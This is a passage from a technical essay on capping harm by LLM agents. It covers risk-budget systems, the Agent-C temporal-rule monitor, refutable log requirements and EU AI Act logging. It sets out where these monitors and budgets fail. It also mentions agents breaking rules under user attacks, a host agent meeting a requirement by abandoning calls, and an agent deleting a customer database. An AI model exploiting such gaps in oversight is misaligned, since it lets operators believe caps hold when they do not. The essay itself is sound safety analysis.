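where $\alpha$ is the share of harmful runs they are willing to accept. The extra 1 treats the next run as harmful, to be cautious. With 492 recorded runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, at most 23 may still cause harm. If the next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the 493 runs is equally likely, its probability of causing a listed harm is at most 5%, averaged over the possible sets of recorded runs.

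In the experiments, 3.5% of runs caused harm with Qwen2.5 and 4.1% with Qwen3, so the method stayed within its budget. But it stopped about half of the Qwen2.5 runs and 99% of the Qwen3 runs. The account also resets with every run, so the method does not cap harm over the agent's lifetime. Over 10,000 runs, a 5% budget permits an expected 500 harmful ones.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds up estimated risk instead. An action with an estimated 2% chance of failing, which would do damage of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 if it failed, adds 0.01 to the total. If the budget is 0.08, the agent can execute eight such actions directly. After that, the system has to check further actions or send them to a person. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected harm from directly executed actions stays within the budget, provided that no estimate is too low.

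This condition is hard to meet, because an estimate that is right on average will often be too low in a particular case. In the simulation Zhang and colleagues used to test the system, the estimates were too low for 54% of the directly executed actions. The actual harm from those actions exceeded the budget by only 2%, or by 10% when the budget was 0.04. But the budget does not cover harm from actions that pass a check and still fail.

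The budget also made the system less safe for the same amount of computation. The share of simulated runs with at least one serious failure was 7.0% without the budget and 11.8% with it. Once the budget ran out, the system used its checks on low-risk actions late in the run, where they prevented little harm.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes TAS, a system closer to the earlier rule for blocking the step that would break a cap. Fixed rules and a language model assign a cost to every step, and TAS adds up these costs. Before the next step, it samples several possible outcomes of the proposed action and takes a weighted average of the most costly ones. It allows the action only if this average fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise it has the agent propose another action, and after several failed attempts it ends the run with a safe standard reply.

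The blocking rule needs an upper limit on each action's cost, but TAS uses an estimate instead. If the worst sampled outcomes cost 4 on average and the remaining budget is 5, TAS allows the action, even though the actual outcome may cost 8. Pan and colleagues do not prove a limit on the total cost.

In tests where the user's own prompt contained the malicious instruction, removing the budget check raised the attack success rate against GPT-5.2 from 48.4% to 81.3%. Against Llama3-70B, the rate returned to 87.8%, exactly the same as with no defense. The check clearly helps, but because this comparison removes all blocking, it doesn't show whether a budget shared across steps works better than a separate limit for each step.

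| System | What it adds up | What it guarantees | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-CARB | Whether the current run has caused a listed harm | A limit on the probability that the next run causes one | The next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones |
| CASEL | Estimated probability of failure times damage, for directly executed actions | A limit on expected harm from those actions | No estimate is too low |
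| TAS | Costs assigned to the steps so far | No proven limit | The scores and samples reflect the real danger |

Counting actual incidents requires none of these assumptions, but an incident can be counted only after it happens. The company can use estimates to decide which actions to block and the count to determine whether the agent has broken its cap.

### Blocking forbidden sequences

A monitor can enforce rules about the order of actions rather than only estimate compliance with them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks every tool call before it takes effect. A typical rule requires a customer-service agent to identify the customer before opening an order. A solver adds the proposed call to the log and determines whether some finite continuation would satisfy all the rules. If none would, the call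 would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C rejects it and makes the language model try again.

On the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases without Agent-C, and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With Agent-C, both always followed them. Task completion also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues added 34 tasks in which a user tries to make the agent break the rules. Without Agent-C, Claude caused harm in more than 20% of the retail ones. With Agent-C, neither model caused any harm. A guard that used a language model to judge each call achieved only 73.8% compliance with models whose weights can be downloaded.

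Some rules require the agent to do something later, such as close every file it opens. Agent-C can apply such a rule only when the agent tries to end the session. Until then, the agent can still close the file, so Agent-C has no reason to reject any other call. If a file is still open when the agent tries to end the session, the session ends with an error. Agent-C can therefore report the violation but can't force the agent to close the file.

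A result of 100% means that the agents obeyed the rules as written. Agent-C also assumes that no other program changes the stored data while it is checking a call. Its rules mainly concern which calls occur and in what order, but they can query stored data, so a developer could enforce a cap by storing the running total and making every risky call conditional on it.

### An audit of published requirements

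*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 30 required properties for systems in which a host agent receives a request, splits it into sub-tasks and passes these to other agents and tools. Sixteen of the properties concern the host agent, and fourteen concern the life of a single sub-task. The table classifies the first 15 host-agent properties by whether a log could refute them.

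| Label in the paper | Example | Number | Can a log refute them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | Every user prompt eventually gets a response | 6 | No |
| Safety | No sub-task starts before those it depends on are complete | 5 | Yes |
| Completeness | Every prompt eventually leads to a plan or a clarifying question | 1 | No |
| Fairness | Every call to another agent eventually gets a response | 2 | No |
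| Reachability | The host agent can reach a state in which it replies | 1 | No |

The liveness, completeness and fairness properties, nine of the 15, have no bad prefix, so no finite log can refute them. The reachability property is a special case because it concerns what the system could do, not what it does in a particular run. A log with a reply confirms it, but a log without one doesn't refute it, because another run might contain a reply.

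Two requirements that no log can refute separately may be refutable together, so we should also check the list as a whole. This gives the same result as checking each requirement separately: a log can refute the list only by showing a breach of one of the five safety properties. Allegrini and colleagues require that a task plan contain no circular dependencies, so after any log that obeys those five properties, the host agent could still run the remaining sub-tasks in order and answer every open request, as long as the tools can still pass their validation and respond.

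This is no defect for the purpose of the paper. Its properties are meant for formal verification, which can prove that every request in a model of the system gets a response. A company that copied the list into a supplier's contract, however, could never use its logs to show a breach of the nine. Two of them could read as follows:

- Instead of "every user prompt eventually gets a response": within 10 minutes of every prompt, the log shows a final answer or a failure notice for that prompt.
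- Instead of "every call to another agent eventually gets a response": within 60 seconds of every call, the log shows a response with the same call number, or an entry in which the host agent abandons the call. The host agent abandons at most 5 of any 100 consecutive calls.

The call number matches each response to its call, which the original formula does not do. A host agent could make a call every minute and get an answer only to every tenth call. Some response would still follow each call, so the run would satisfy the original formula.

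The host agent can't force another company's agent to answer, but it can always record that it has stopped waiting. Without the limit on abandoned calls, the host agent could comply by giving up on every call.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as safety components of critical digital infrastructure and systems that screen job applicants. The server agent would fall under these rules only if it worked as such a safety component. The Act originally scheduled these duties for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

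The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act prescribes minimum contents, including the start and end time of each use, only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. It does not require the records to include a cost for each event or a running total.

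Providers and users of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. A company that deletes its logs after six months may no longer be able to show that a system exceeded a cap covering its whole lifetime.

Suppose the server agent causes one incident a week. It breaks the cap of 50 in week 51. By then, the log covers only the last 26 weeks and contains about 26 incidents. After five years, the agent has caused 260 incidents, more than five times the cap, and the log still contains about 26. Deletion has in effect turned the cap into a rolling-window limit of 50 incidents in any six months, which an agent can meet while causing 100 incidents every year.

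The company can prevent this by storing one number. Before it deletes old entries, it adds their incidents to a stored total $S$. If the remaining log contains $k$ incidents, the running total is

$$C_n = S + k.$$

Nobody can recheck the stored total once the entries are gone, so the company may also want to keep a line about each incident, with its date and the version of the agent. Other refutable requirements need similarly little:

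| Requirement | Does the log need times? | What to keep when deleting old entries |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 incidents in total | No | The running total |
| At most 1 incident in any 1,000 steps | No, but it needs step numbers | The step of the last incident |
| At most 2 restarts in any 6 hours | Yes | The times of the last two restarts |
| Every outage ends within 60 minutes | Yes | The start of the current outage |
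| Allowance of $10 + 0.001n$ | No, but it needs step numbers | The running total and the number of steps |

The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they reach the market. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. A stored total would fit into this monitoring, although a provider could also meet the duty with other data.

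### A legal threshold on a running total

The Act itself uses a running total in its rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The rules for such models have applied since August 2025. Crossing the threshold is legal but brings extra duties, and the provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk.

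"The training computation is at most $10^{25}$ operations" has the same form as the cap on incidents, so a record can refute it. As with incidents, the result depends on what people count. According to the Act's recitals, the total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release. A developer might use $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations for pre-training, $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ for synthetic data and $10^{24}$ for fine-tuning. Each phase is below the threshold, but the total, $1.05 \times 10^{25}$, is above it.

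The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model *will* cross it. In the second case, the recorded total is not yet above $10^{25}$, but the provider knows from its training plan that it will be. Similarly, the company knew that more than 50 incidents would follow once the agent had deleted the customer database.
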